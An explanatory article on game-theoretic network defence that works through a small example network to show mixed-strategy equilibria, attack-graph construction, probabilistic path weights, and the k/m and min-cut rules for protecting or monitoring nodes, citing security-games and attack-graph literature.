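# Defending a Network with Limited Resources: Equilibria Between Node Protection and Attack Paths

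## The game between a defender and an intruder

Network security games are mathematical models of a contest between an intruder, who must pass through points in a network to reach something valuable, and a defender, who can guard only some of those points. The intruder's best route and the defender's best choice of points to guard depend on each other. Game theory, the mathematics of such interdependent choices, is used to work out what both sides should do.

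*Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) presents an early model of this kind, in which an evader picks a route between two points of a network and an inspector sets up a checkpoint on one link. The inspector represented American and allied forces trying to intercept drugs on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean. Related models later came into daily use in physical security, for example to place checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and assign air marshals to flights (Korzhyk, 2013, *Security Games*). In a computer network, the routes run from machine to machine, and an attack graph shows the steps by which an intruder can move from entry points to targets.

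### A network with three ways in

Take a small company with a database, t, that an attacker wants to reach. The attacker starts at the internet, s, and can move along these links:

- s to W (a web server), and s to V (a VPN server, through which staff log in from outside)
- W to F (a file server), and W to A (an admin server)
- V to A
- F to t, and A to t

An attack path is a route through an attack graph from an entry point to a target. This network has three attack paths, W-F, W-A and V-A, each named after its two middle machines.

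The defender's budget, meaning the number of protections or the amount of hardening available, is enough to fully protect one of the machines W, V, F and A. An allocation is one definite choice of what to protect within the budget, so the defender has four possible allocations. The attack fails if the attacker's path meets the protected machine, and otherwise it is certain to succeed.

Real attack graphs are more complicated. *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games* (Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) includes a small one in which an intruder also goes from the internet through a web server or an office PC to a database. But each exploit works only with some probability (0.4 for the one that opens the database), and trying it lowers the attacker's payoff. If every step is certain to work, the whole game fits in a table whose entries are the attacker's probabilities of success.

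| Protected machine | Path W-F | Path W-A | Path V-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| V | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each cell needs only one number because any increase in the attacker's chance of success is an equal loss for the defender. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game. It is a simplification. In the model of Durkota and colleagues, the defender pays for every honeypot (a fake machine or service that reveals an intruder who touches it) and the attacker pays for every exploit, so one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss. In one outcome of their example, the defender loses 120 while the attacker gains 150.

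### Why a fixed protection fails

Every row of the table contains a 1. If the defender protects A, the attacker goes through W and F. If the defender protects W, the attacker goes through V and A. Protecting V leaves both paths through W open, and protecting F leaves both paths through A open. So if the protection is fixed and the attacker knows about it, the attacker succeeds with probability 1, as they would with no protection.

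Keeping the protected node secret helps only until the attacker discovers it, whether by scanning the network or by failing once at A. Even if the secret holds, no pair of definite choices is stable. Suppose the defender protects A and the attacker takes W-F. The defender would do better to protect W. The attacker would then do better to take V-A, and against V-A the defender would do better to protect A again. No other cell is stable either, because where the entry is 0, the attacker can find a 1 in the same row, and where it is 1, the defender can find a 0 in the same column.

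A saddle point is a cell from which neither player wants to move (Karlin and Peres, 2015, *Game Theory, Alive*). When a table has one, each player makes a single choice and keeps to it. This table has none, and Karlin and Peres note that most zero-sum games have none either.

### Protecting at random

The defender can solve this problem by randomising, which means playing a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over a player's definite choices. For example, an analyst who has time to watch one machine closely each night might toss a coin to choose between W and V. The attacker may know all about the coin but cannot know how it landed that night.

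(The picture matters, because randomising suits protections that a defender can move around. A patch that stays in place for a year is a fixed choice, however the defender arrived at it, and an attacker has a year to find out where it is.)

Against the coin toss between W and V, path W-F fails on the nights when the analyst watches W and succeeds on the nights when the analyst watches V, so its probability of success is 1/2. The same goes for W-A. Path V-A fails when the analyst watches V and succeeds otherwise, again 1/2. Other mixtures do worse, or differently:

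| Defender's mixed strategy | W-F | W-A | V-A | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W 1/2, V 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| W 3/4, V 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| V 1/2, F 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| W 1/2, A 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all four, 1/4 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A best response is a player's best choice against a given strategy of the other player. If the defender protects W with probability 3/4 and V with probability 1/4, the attacker's best response is the path V-A, which succeeds three times in four. If the defender instead protects V or F with equal probability, the best response is W-A, which always succeeds because it passes through neither machine. Randomizing therefore helps the defender only if it uses the right machines and probabilities.

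A careful defender looks at the last column. The minimax strategy is the defender's strategy that makes the attacker's best result as low as possible, and the table suggests that the lowest possible value is 1/2. Paths W-F and V-A have no machine in common, so a single protection can stop only one of them. An attacker who tosses a coin between these two paths therefore gets through at least half the time, whatever the defender does. The defender can hold the attacker to 1/2 by tossing a coin between protecting W and protecting V.

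### Checking that neither side wants to change

The defender protects W or V with probability 1/2 each, and the attacker independently takes W-F or V-A with probability 1/2 each. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, and the attacker succeeds in two of them: V-A when W is protected, and W-F when V is protected. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability 1/2.

This pair is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing alone. To check it, hold one side still and try every definite choice of the other. With the defender's coin toss held still, the attacker gets:

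- on W-F: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2
- on W-A: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2
- on V-A: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

With the attacker's coin toss held still, the attacker's success is:

- if the defender protects W: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2
- if the defender protects V: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2
- if the defender protects F: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2
- if the defender protects A: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

The attacker cannot get more than 1/2 by switching paths, and the defender cannot get the figure below 1/2 by switching machines. Mixtures need no separate check. The result of a mixture is an average of the results of its definite choices, and an average cannot beat the best of them. Karlin and Peres state the test in general form: all the choices a player actually uses must give that player the same result, and no unused choice may give a better one. (Finding the probabilities in the first place takes a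 method of its own, which for larger games means linear programming.)

The value of the game, the attacker's expected result when both sides play optimally, is 1/2. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices has such a value. With mixed strategies, the lowest limit the defender can put on the attacker's expected result equals the highest expected result the attacker can guarantee. If both sides must make definite choices in this network, the lowest limit the defender can guarantee is 1, and the highest result the attacker can guarantee is 0.

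All three paths do equally well against the defender's strategy, but the attacker still needs the coin toss to stay unpredictable. If the attacker always took W-F, the defender would always protect W and block every attack. Randomizing over all three paths is also a mistake. If the attacker uses each with probability 1/3, the defender can protect W, which lies on two of them, and reduce the attacker's chance of success to 1/3. Path W-A shares a machine with each of the other two, so using it lets the defender cover two of the attacker's paths by protecting one machine. The attacker's only optimal strategy leaves W-A out.

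The defender has more freedom, because three of the mixtures in the second table hold the attacker to 1/2, and each forms an equilibrium with the attacker's coin toss. In some games, two players who have different equilibria in mind may end up in neither, but Nash (1950) observed in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, the note that introduced the concept, that all equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same expectations. The defender can choose any of the three mixtures and keep the guarantee. The mixtures differ against an attacker who blunders. An even split between W and A stops path W-A every time, while an even split between W and V stops it only half the time, so W and A are the slightly better pair to randomise over on this network.

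It also doesn't hurt the defender if the attacker learns the probabilities in advance. Korzhyk points out that in two-player zero-sum games, the strategy to commit to openly and the Nash equilibrium strategy are both the minimax strategy. Games of this form are still used. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compute one to guide AI agents that attack and defend networks. The defender in their game inspects nodes at random, and the attacker chooses a path.

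Even with an expected result of 1/2, on any given night the attacker either gets the database or does not. Durkota and colleagues note that the outcomes of their own strategies also vary, because the strategies need randomness to be hard to predict. A defender who finds 1/2 unacceptable has reason to ask for a larger budget, since no strategy does better with this one.

### Why a ranking of machines is not enough

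Security teams often work from a ranked list instead. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes several lines of work that score vulnerabilities and rank them for administrators, who then decide what to fix. A natural score on the example network is the number of attack paths through each machine. W and A each score 2, and V and F each score 1. If the tie goes to A because it is next to the database, the defender protects A, and the attacker succeeds by taking W-F.

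The score was correct when the defender computed it, but protecting A made it wrong. The only path still open is W-F, so protecting F, which had ranked near the bottom, would now stop every remaining attack, while protecting V would achieve nothing. If the defender had protected W instead, V and A would matter and F would be worth nothing. A machine's importance depends on what else the defender protects and how the attacker responds, so a fixed list can't record it.

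The ranking is somewhat informative, since its top two items are W and A, and randomising evenly between them is a minimax strategy. But a defender who always protects the top item is certain to lose, and the scores don't show that the defender should randomise.

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that a list of the most likely terrorist attacks can change which attack the terrorists choose, whereas a list of the towns most at risk from earthquakes has no effect on where the next earthquake happens. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably would not work, and picks the middle one. The two attacks the experts thought most likely now have probability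 zero. In another example, the attacker attempts whatever the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed, so any ranking, even a random one, comes true.

A ranking of targets can mislead the defender even if the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. Brown and Cox imagine two targets, where an attack on A would succeed with probability 0.3 and an attack on B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at each of the two. A ranking puts B first and sends the whole budget there. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether the attack on B would work, then 40% of the time it would not, and the attacker turns to A. Defending B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. They add that if the attacker's research reveals little, the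 defender should put everything on B. The best allocation therefore depends on what the attacker can learn and do, which a ranking of targets leaves out.

On a larger network, how much this hurts the defender depends on how many alternative routes there are. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) compares defences on an attack graph with 33 nodes and 57 edges, where an intruder has four largely independent lines of attack. Guarding the shortest path only moved the intruder to a parallel one, leaving a 0.275 probability of a successful attack. The game-theoretic defence reduced this to 0.09. Both figures are calculated for a modelled intruder who plays well, so they are useful for comparing the two defences but not for predicting real break-in rates. The game-theoretic defence gave priority to nodes shared by several lines of attack, which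 a count of paths would also have favoured.

A defender can also do badly by considering the attacker's reaction but predicting it wrongly. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) study intruders who can switch routes during an attack, and warn that planning on the assumption that the attacker follows a rule of thumb can badly hurt the defender. On the example network, a defender who assumes that the attacker always heads for the admin server will protect A every night and lose the database to an attacker who goes through the file server.

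## Attack graphs and when an attack is a path

The attack paths in the example network were given, but the defender of a real network has to work them out from the machines, their flaws and the firewall rules between them. The defender also has to decide what the nodes and edges represent. In some kinds of attack graph, not every attack is a path, so they fit poorly with a game in which the attacker's only choice is a path.

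### From lists of flaws to a graph

By the late 1990s, administrators could scan a machine and get a list of weaknesses to patch. Phillips and Swiler (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, objected that scanners did not link these weaknesses into complete attacks or consider the network as a whole. They credited the basic notion of an attack graph to Fred Cohen, a colleague at Sandia National Laboratories. Each node in their graph represents a stage of an attack, defined by which machines the intruder has reached, with what level of access, and what the intruder has changed so far. Each edge is a single action that moves the attack to its next stage, taken either by the intruder or by an unwitting helper who runs a Trojan horse.

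Phillips and Swiler's design needs a library of attack templates (general descriptions of known attacks and the conditions each requires), a file describing the network, and a profile of the assumed attacker's skills and equipment. The program starts from the goal and looks for templates that end there. It keeps those whose conditions the network and the attacker meet, then repeats the search from each new node. Because the program joins pieces of different attacks, a path can describe an attack nobody has seen before. In 1998 this was still mostly a plan, and Phillips and Swiler said they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size.

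### What a node stands for

**State graphs** are closest to the Sandia idea. Each node represents everything the model records about the network and the intruder at one moment. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues defined such graphs formally in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. Their attack graph consists of states and the permitted moves between them. Some states are initial states, and some are success states, in which the intruder has reached the goal. An attack is a sequence of permitted moves from an initial state to a success state, so every attack is a path by definition.

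The number of snapshots can grow quickly, which is a problem for this approach. On the example network, the intruder either controls or does not control each of W, V, F, A and t, which makes 32 combinations, 18 of which can occur. Sheyner and colleagues found 101 reachable states in a network with two target machines. After they added two more machines, four more kinds of attack and some new flaws, there were 6,190. The attack graph for this larger network had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build.

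**Dependency graphs** split the snapshot into separate facts. Each node is one fact, such as "the intruder controls F", and the graph records which facts each exploit requires and produces. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002), in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, pointed out that the enlarged network above would need at most 229 nodes in this form, one for each yes-or-no fact in the model.

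Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, gave dependency graphs a logical form with two kinds of node. A fact node is an OR, so it holds if any one of the steps leading to it works. A derivation node represents a step and is an AND, so it works only if all the facts it depends on hold. In the example network, "the intruder controls A" is an OR node with two steps leading to it, one starting from W and one from V.

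**Access graphs** record who can take control of what. The best-known tool for mapping them, BloodHound, covers Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, groups and computers. In an example from BloodHound's documentation (SpecterOps, *Traversable Edges*), the Service Desk group can reset Bob's password, so an edge runs from the group to Bob. An intruder who controls a member of the group can log in as Bob and use whatever Bob may use. Robbins (2025), a co-creator of BloodHound, writes in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* that the first version had only three kinds of node (users, computers and groups) and three kinds of edge. He attributes much of the tool's early success to how well this simple design connected things. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* defines an attack path as a chain of abusable privileges and user behaviors. Most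 of these edges come from permissions and logins rather than software flaws, so patching does not remove them.

### Building a graph from a scan

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, describe a tool that turns scan results into attacks by logical deduction. One of their examples has the same shape as the path W-F: a web server faces the internet, a file server sits behind it, and a workstation holds a confidential project plan. The tool goes through these steps:

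1. A scanner on each machine lists its flaws and services. The web server program has a known flaw and listens on port 80. On the file server, the service that lets other machines mount its directories has a flaw too.
2. A public vulnerability database supplies the effect of each flaw. Both let a remote attacker run code with the privileges of the flawed program.
3. The firewall settings show who can send traffic to whom. The internet can reach port 80 on the web server, and only the web server can reach the file server from outside the internal network.
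4. The tool writes all this down as facts and applies general rules to them. One rule is that if a program with such a flaw listens on a port, and the intruder can send traffic to that port, the intruder can run code on that machine.
5. Each conclusion becomes a new fact, and the tool goes on until no rule yields anything new.

Each conclusion leads to the next. The intruder can reach the web server and therefore run code on it. From there, the intruder can reach the file server, take it over and change any file on it. The workstation loads its programs from the file server, so the intruder plants a Trojan horse among them. When an innocent user runs it, the intruder controls the workstation and can read the plan.

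To build a graph from this, the 2006 tool of Ou and colleagues logs every successful use of a rule. Each use becomes a derivation node, with edges linking it to the facts it needed and the fact it produced. In their version of the example, the file server also shares its directories too freely, which gives the intruder a second way to change files. The fact "the intruder can change files on the file server" therefore has two derivation nodes. Both depend on the web server, so protecting that machine stops the whole attack.

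The result can differ a lot from a list of flaws. When the 2005 team ran MulVAL on part of a real network with seven hundred users, the scanner found four flaws on the workstations. Only one, in a library for reading images, let an outsider in, and the administrators patched it. The other three required an intruder to be on the machine already. Because the administrators trusted their local users, they could leave those flaws unpatched and avoid a reboot.

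### Why keeping every privilege keeps the graph small

Dependency graphs are small because of an assumption called monotonicity, under which the intruder's actions never remove an ability the intruder already has. Once the intruder controls W, the intruder controls it for the rest of the analysis.

Suppose an intruder can break into each of twenty internet-facing machines. A state graph needs a node for every combination of captured machines, which is 2^20, or 1,048,576. Under monotonicity, capturing one machine never prevents the capture of another, so the order of the break-ins doesn't matter. The tool can derive once, for each machine, that it can be captured, and then stop. Ou and colleagues (2006) prove that the size of their graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines, and they generated graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on an ordinary desktop computer.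 When they ran the state-graph tool of Sheyner and colleagues on ten machines with five flaws each, it took about 15 minutes and produced 10 million edges.

The assumption is not strictly true. One standard exploit crashes the remote-login service it attacks, so the intruder loses that service. Ammann and colleagues reply that the exploit also gives the intruder full control of the machine, which is usually enough to restart the service. When an exploit uses up a network port, they argue, a clever attacker can switch the port back and forth between two uses. Their laboratory spent more than a year encoding exploits from training courses for penetration testers and found none that fit the assumption worse than these.

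It fits less well when an attack involves breaking things. *Safety Graph* (2026), which studies industrial control systems, lets an attack make facts false as well as true. Some researchers keep the full state graph and try to generate it faster. *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (2025) describes work that explores the states with many processor threads at once.

For a game, the more worrying exception to monotonicity is the defender, who can take away an intruder's privilege by throwing them off the admin server. Ammann and colleagues leave out the case in which the defender catches the intruder. A monotonic graph therefore suits a defender who protects machines in advance, as in the example, better than one who responds during the attack.

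### The likeliest path as a shortest path

So far every unprotected step has succeeded with certainty. If each step instead succeeds with some probability, given that the earlier ones have, the probability of completing a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Here are made-up numbers for the example network:

- s to W: 0.9, and s to V: 0.4
- W to F: 0.5, and W to A: 0.3
- V to A: 0.9
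- F to t: 0.8, and A to t: 0.9

Path W-F succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. To find the best path on a large graph, it would be hopeless to multiply out every path, but Phillips and Swiler noted that a logarithm turns the problem into one that computers solve easily. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. So give each edge the length −ln(p), where p is its probability of success and ln is the natural logarithm. A path with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ then has the length

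−ln(p₁p₂p₃) = −ln(p₁) − ln(p₂) − ln(p₃),

and the likeliest path is the shortest one. Certain steps have length 0, and unlikely steps are long.

| Path | Probability | Lengths of the steps | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-F | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 0.105 + 0.693 + 0.223 | 1.022 |
| W-A | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.243 | 0.105 + 1.204 + 0.105 | 1.415 |
| V-A | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324 | 0.916 + 0.105 + 0.105 | 1.127 |

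(The totals come from unrounded lengths.) A length L converts back to a probability as e^(−L), so a length of 1.022 gives e^(−1.022) ≈ 0.36. Probabilities are never above 1, so their logarithms are never positive, and taking minus the logarithm makes every length zero or more. Standard route-finding methods such as Dijkstra's algorithm work on lengths like these and are very fast.

Sheyner and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities are chances of staying unnoticed. An intruder wants to take over the second of two machines. An alarm system watches traffic from outside but not traffic between the machines. The intruder's best plan is to break into the first machine, which goes unnoticed with probability 0.2, and do everything else from there. An alarm on the second machine, which would notice the last step one time in five, lowers the intruder's chance of staying unnoticed to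 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Watching the link between the machines lowers it more, to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, because the intruder's best plan is then to attack the second machine directly, in two steps that go unnoticed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.05.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is right only if the steps are independent. If W and F run the same flawed program, and the intruder's exploit for it either works on both or on neither, with probability 0.5, then the chance of taking both machines is 0.5, not 0.25. The probabilities are also only estimates. If the step from s to V succeeded with probability 0.45 instead of 0.4, V-A would overtake W-F. Phillips and Swiler therefore recommended looking at all the paths that come close to the best one and treating the edges that many of them share as the likely weak points.

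Considering only the most likely path also understates what a persistent attacker can do, because an attacker who fails on one path may be able to try another.

### When one step needs two things

Suppose the example network changes so that the database accepts connections only from the admin server (A) and requires a password kept on the file server (F). The intruder now needs both servers. Path W-F provides only the password, and paths W-A and V-A provide only the connection, so no single path is an attack any more. An attack now consists of one branch to F and another to A through W or V, with the two branches meeting at the database.

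Suppose again that every step is certain to succeed, as in the first version of the game, and that the defender hasn't noticed the change. The defender still plays the game with three attack paths, which has a value of 1/2. The table compares that game's predictions with what would happen.

| Defender's strategy | Attacker's best result, by the path game | Attacker's real result |
|---|---|---|
| F every night | 1 | 0 |
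| W 1/2, V 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| W 1/2, A 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| all four, 1/4 each | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The attacker now needs every branch, so the defender can stop every attack by protecting F every night, a strategy that was useless in the path game. Protecting W or A every night works equally well. The true value of the game is therefore 0, and the defender has no reason to randomise. Tossing a coin each night to choose between W and V, which is optimal in the path game, loses the database on half of all nights.

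The logarithm trick also fails when an intruder needs to hold both F and A. If the step from s to V succeeds with probability 0.32 and the other step probabilities stay as above, the most likely path to F succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The most likely path to A goes through V, with probability 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.288, against 0.27 through W. Taking both paths succeeds with probability 0.45 × 0.288 = 0.13. But an intruder who reaches both F and A through W has to break into W only once, and succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135, so combining the most likely paths doesn't give the most likely attack. This makes the search much harder on large graphs. Ammann and colleagues note that finding an attack with no unnecessary exploits is easy, but finding the one with the fewest exploits is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

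Some attack steps in real networks require several conditions at once. Ammann and colleagues describe a file-copying exploit with four preconditions: the intruder needs a shell on the attacking machine, the copying program there, a network connection to the victim, and the victim's trust. Often the intruder has to gain only one of the conditions because the rest are fixed features of the network, and a path still describes the attack. A path no longer describes it when the intruder has to gain two or more conditions separately.

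BloodHound merges the conditions for an attack step into a single edge, so the attack can still be represented as a path. For example, the DCSync attack, which tricks Active Directory into handing over password data, needs two permissions, GetChanges and GetChangesAll. Neither is enough for this attack alone, so path-finding ignores both. SpecterOps explains that BloodHound looks for the combination and adds a DCSync edge that path-finding can cross. Without that edge, the defender would miss a real attack.

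Merging several conditions into one edge loses information, which Robbins illustrates with an attack on the certificates that Windows networks use to prove identity. The attack depends on nine conditions spread over several objects, and BloodHound merges them all into one edge. The edge alone doesn't show an attacker which certificate template to abuse or a defender what to fix, so BloodHound has a panel that lists the parts. A game that treats the merged edge as one thing to protect loses the same information. The defender could stop the attack by breaking any one of the nine conditions, and some surely take less effort to break than others.

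Phillips and Swiler had suggested something similar in 1998, treating the capture of two accounts as one event because they expected few attacks to need more than a handful of accounts at once. *SPEAR* (2025) instead uses a hypergraph, in which one edge can start from several nodes. In a state graph, "the intruder holds both F and A" is a single state, so the attack is a path again. But protecting one machine can then remove several nodes. On the original example network, protecting F removes 8 of the 18 reachable states, so a game on the state graph has to track which nodes each protection removes.

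### Where the numbers come from

A game with uncertain steps needs a probability of success for every edge. BloodHound mostly avoids this because it treats each edge as either present or absent, but it still relies on judgement. Its designers assume that no firewall blocks the connections an attacker needs, because they found little internal separation in hundreds of company networks. As a result, some edges show steps that an attacker could not take.

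Many attack graphs take their probabilities from severity scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) divides the score by ten, so an exploit of a flaw rated 8.8 succeeds with probability 0.88. This is convenient but hard to justify, because the score also reflects the damage a flaw can do. An easy exploit with mild effects therefore gets a low probability of success. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) makes a better choice by using the part of the score that rates how easy a flaw is to exploit, though it takes this from version 2 of CVSS, which is long out of date.

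Data on real attacks are another source. According to *VulRG* (2025), the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw in the wild within the next 30 days. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026), whose case study is a control system for water treatment plants, combines these estimates with automatically generated attack graphs. But the game needs the probability that an attempted exploit succeeds, which EPSS does not measure. A flaw that few criminals try to exploit may have a tiny score and still work every time for an intruder targeting a particular database.

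*Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) rates a flaw by taking the largest of its EPSS score and two measures of whether attackers have already used it. For flaws with no public identifier, it instead multiplies CVSS ratings for things like how complex the attack is and whether a user has to help. Taking the largest figure is cautious for each flaw, but it can also shrink the differences between paths, which the defender needs in order to choose.

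The most direct way to estimate an attack's success rate is to try it. Phillips and Swiler proposed polling experts, counting past attacks, and putting test machines on the internet as a public challenge. Red teams, specialists hired to attack an organisation's own network, could supply success rates for one network at a time. *HAVE* (2026) automates part of this by running a library of proven exploits against the actual machine and using the measured results in place of severity scores. These results reflect the machine's own defences, which no general score can include, but cover only the exploits in the library. Sheyner and colleagues, by contrast, say they assigned the detection probabilities in their example arbitrarily. Wrong numbers can lead the defender to protect the wrong machine, so it matters how a game's numbers were obtained.

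Edge weights can instead represent the money, effort or time an attacker spends. These weights add up along a path without logarithms. Phillips and Swiler thought time especially useful. If an attack step takes six hours on average, a defender who has a test that detects it should run the test more often than every six hours.

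## One protected node against one attack path

On the original example network, where every unprotected step always succeeds, protecting one node limits the attacker's success probability to 1/2. The same reasoning works on a network of any size, and that probability depends on the size of the network's smallest cut.

A cut is a set of nodes that every attack path crosses at least once. The pair {W, V} is a cut of the example network, because nobody gets in from the internet without passing one of these machines. {F, A} and {W, A} are cuts too. A minimum cut is the smallest cut, or the least costly one if the nodes have costs. Here it has two nodes, since no single machine lies on all three paths. (The entry point and the target don't count, because the defender can protect neither the internet nor, in this model, the database itself.)

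### The k/m rule

Suppose protection is perfect, every target is worth the same, the smallest cut has m nodes, and the defender can protect k nodes, where k is at most m. If both sides play optimally, the defender stops the attack with probability k/m, and the value of the game is 1 − k/m.

To guarantee at least k/m, the defender takes a minimum cut and protects k of its m nodes, with every group of k equally likely. If m = 5 and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs and each node belongs to four of them, so the defender protects any given node with probability 4/10, or 2/5. In general the probability is k/m. Every attack path crosses the cut somewhere, so the defender stops it with probability k/m or more. (A simpler draw works as well. Arrange the five nodes in a circle, pick one at random, and protect it and the next one round. This uses only five pairs and still protects each node two times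 in five.)

Suppose there are m node-disjoint attack paths, meaning that no two share a machine, and the attacker takes each with probability 1/m. A protected machine lies on at most one of these paths, so k protections stop the attack with probability at most k/m. Since the defender can also guarantee k/m, these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The attacker's half of the proof assumes that m node-disjoint paths exist, which Karl Menger proved in 1927 is always true. There can't be more than m, because each path needs its own node in the cut. It is harder to show that there are never fewer, and picking paths one at a time can make this look false. If the first path picked on the example network is W-A, no other path avoids both W and A, so the count seems to stop at one. But a second path can come through V and take over A if the first is rerouted from A to F. That leaves W-F and V-A,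 which are disjoint. Algorithms can do this rerouting systematically. For paths that share no edges, *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing* (Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2012) cites a method that finds the largest disjoint collection, and a minimum cut, in a time that grows at most with the square of the number of edges.

Calinescu and colleagues study games in which a network designer chooses routes for data and a malicious attacker breaks into c links, so their attacker plays the role that the defender plays here. The attacker's best plan is again to draw the c links at random from a suitable cut.

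Under the k/m rule, each extra protection lowers the attacker's success probability by the same amount. With m = 5, the probability falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 as the defender goes from no protections to five. The number of machines in the network matters only through its effect on m. A company with a thousand machines behind a single gateway has m = 1, so one protection at the gateway stops every attack. The defender can also reduce m by changing the network. If the example company switched off its VPN server, every remaining path would go through W, and one protection would be enough.

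### When an inspection can miss

A defender often can't block a machine and can only monitor it, and monitoring can miss an intruder. In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, Washburn and Wood give each link a known probability that an inspector there detects a passing evader. Here the defender monitors one machine, i, and detects an intruder passing through it with probability p(i). An undetected intruder reaches the database.

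Take p = 0.8 for the web server and the admin server, 0.5 for the VPN server and 0.4 for the file server, where staff copy files all day and a thief is hard to tell from a colleague. Let x(i) be the probability that the defender inspects machine i, and let d be the detection probability that the defender can guarantee. The best x is the solution of a linear program, which is the task of making one sum as large or small as possible while other sums stay within limits:

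- Make d as large as possible, such that
- 0.8·x(W) + 0.4·x(F) ≥ d (path W-F)
- 0.8·x(W) + 0.8·x(A) ≥ d (path W-A)
- 0.5·x(V) + 0.8·x(A) ≥ d (path V-A)
- x(W) + x(V) + x(F) + x(A) = 1, with no x below 0.

The detection probabilities along a path add up because the defender inspects only one machine a night, so an intruder on W-A can't encounter inspections at both machines.

A change of variables turns this into a problem about cuts. Define z(i) = p(i)·x(i)/d. Dividing each path condition by d gives

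z(W) + z(F) ≥ 1, z(W) + z(A) ≥ 1, z(V) + z(A) ≥ 1.

Since x(i) = d·z(i)/p(i), the condition that the x's add up to 1 becomes

1.25·z(W) + 2·z(V) + 2.5·z(F) + 1.25·z(A) = 1/d.

The numbers in front of the z's are 1/p(i), the capacities of the machines. Making d as large as possible now means making this sum as small as possible. If z is 1 for the machines in some cut and 0 for the others, every path condition holds, and the sum is the total capacity of the cut. So each cut gives the defender a strategy, with d = 1 divided by the cut's capacity:

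| Cut | Capacity | Inspection probabilities | Detection guaranteed | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {W, A} | 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5 | W 0.5, A 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {W, V} | 1.25 + 2 = 3.25 | W 0.385, V 0.615 | 0.308 | 0.692 |
| {F, A} | 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 | F 0.667, A 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.733 |

The cheapest cut is {W, A}. That leaves the possibility that some fractional z, which isn't a cut at all, costs less than 2.5. To rule it out, think of the machines as pipes and send a flow from the internet to the database, such that no machine carries more than its capacity. One such flow sends 1.25 units along W-F and 1.25 along V-A. Multiply the path conditions for W-F and V-A by 1.25 and add them:

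1.25·z(W) + 1.25·z(F) + 1.25·z(V) + 1.25·z(A) ≥ 2.5.

Each 1.25 on the left is at most the capacity of its machine, so the sum the defender wants to minimize is also at least 2.5. The same argument works for any flow on any network, and by the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the smallest capacity of any cut. With perfect protection, every capacity is 1, the largest flow is a set of m disjoint paths, and the theorem reduces to Menger's theorem.

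The flow also gives the attacker's strategy, which is to choose each path with probability equal to its share of the total flow, here 1/2 for W-F and 1/2 for V-A. Machine i carries at most 1/p(i) of the 2.5 units of flow, so the attacker passes through it with probability at most 1/(2.5·p(i)). An inspection there therefore detects the attacker with probability at most 1/2.5 = 0.4.

The equilibrium is easy to check by hand. If the defender inspects W or A with probability 1/2 each, the attacker faces these chances of detection:

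- on W-F: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- on W-A: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8
- on V-A: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

If the attacker takes W-F or V-A with probability 1/2 each, the defender's chances are:

- inspecting W: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
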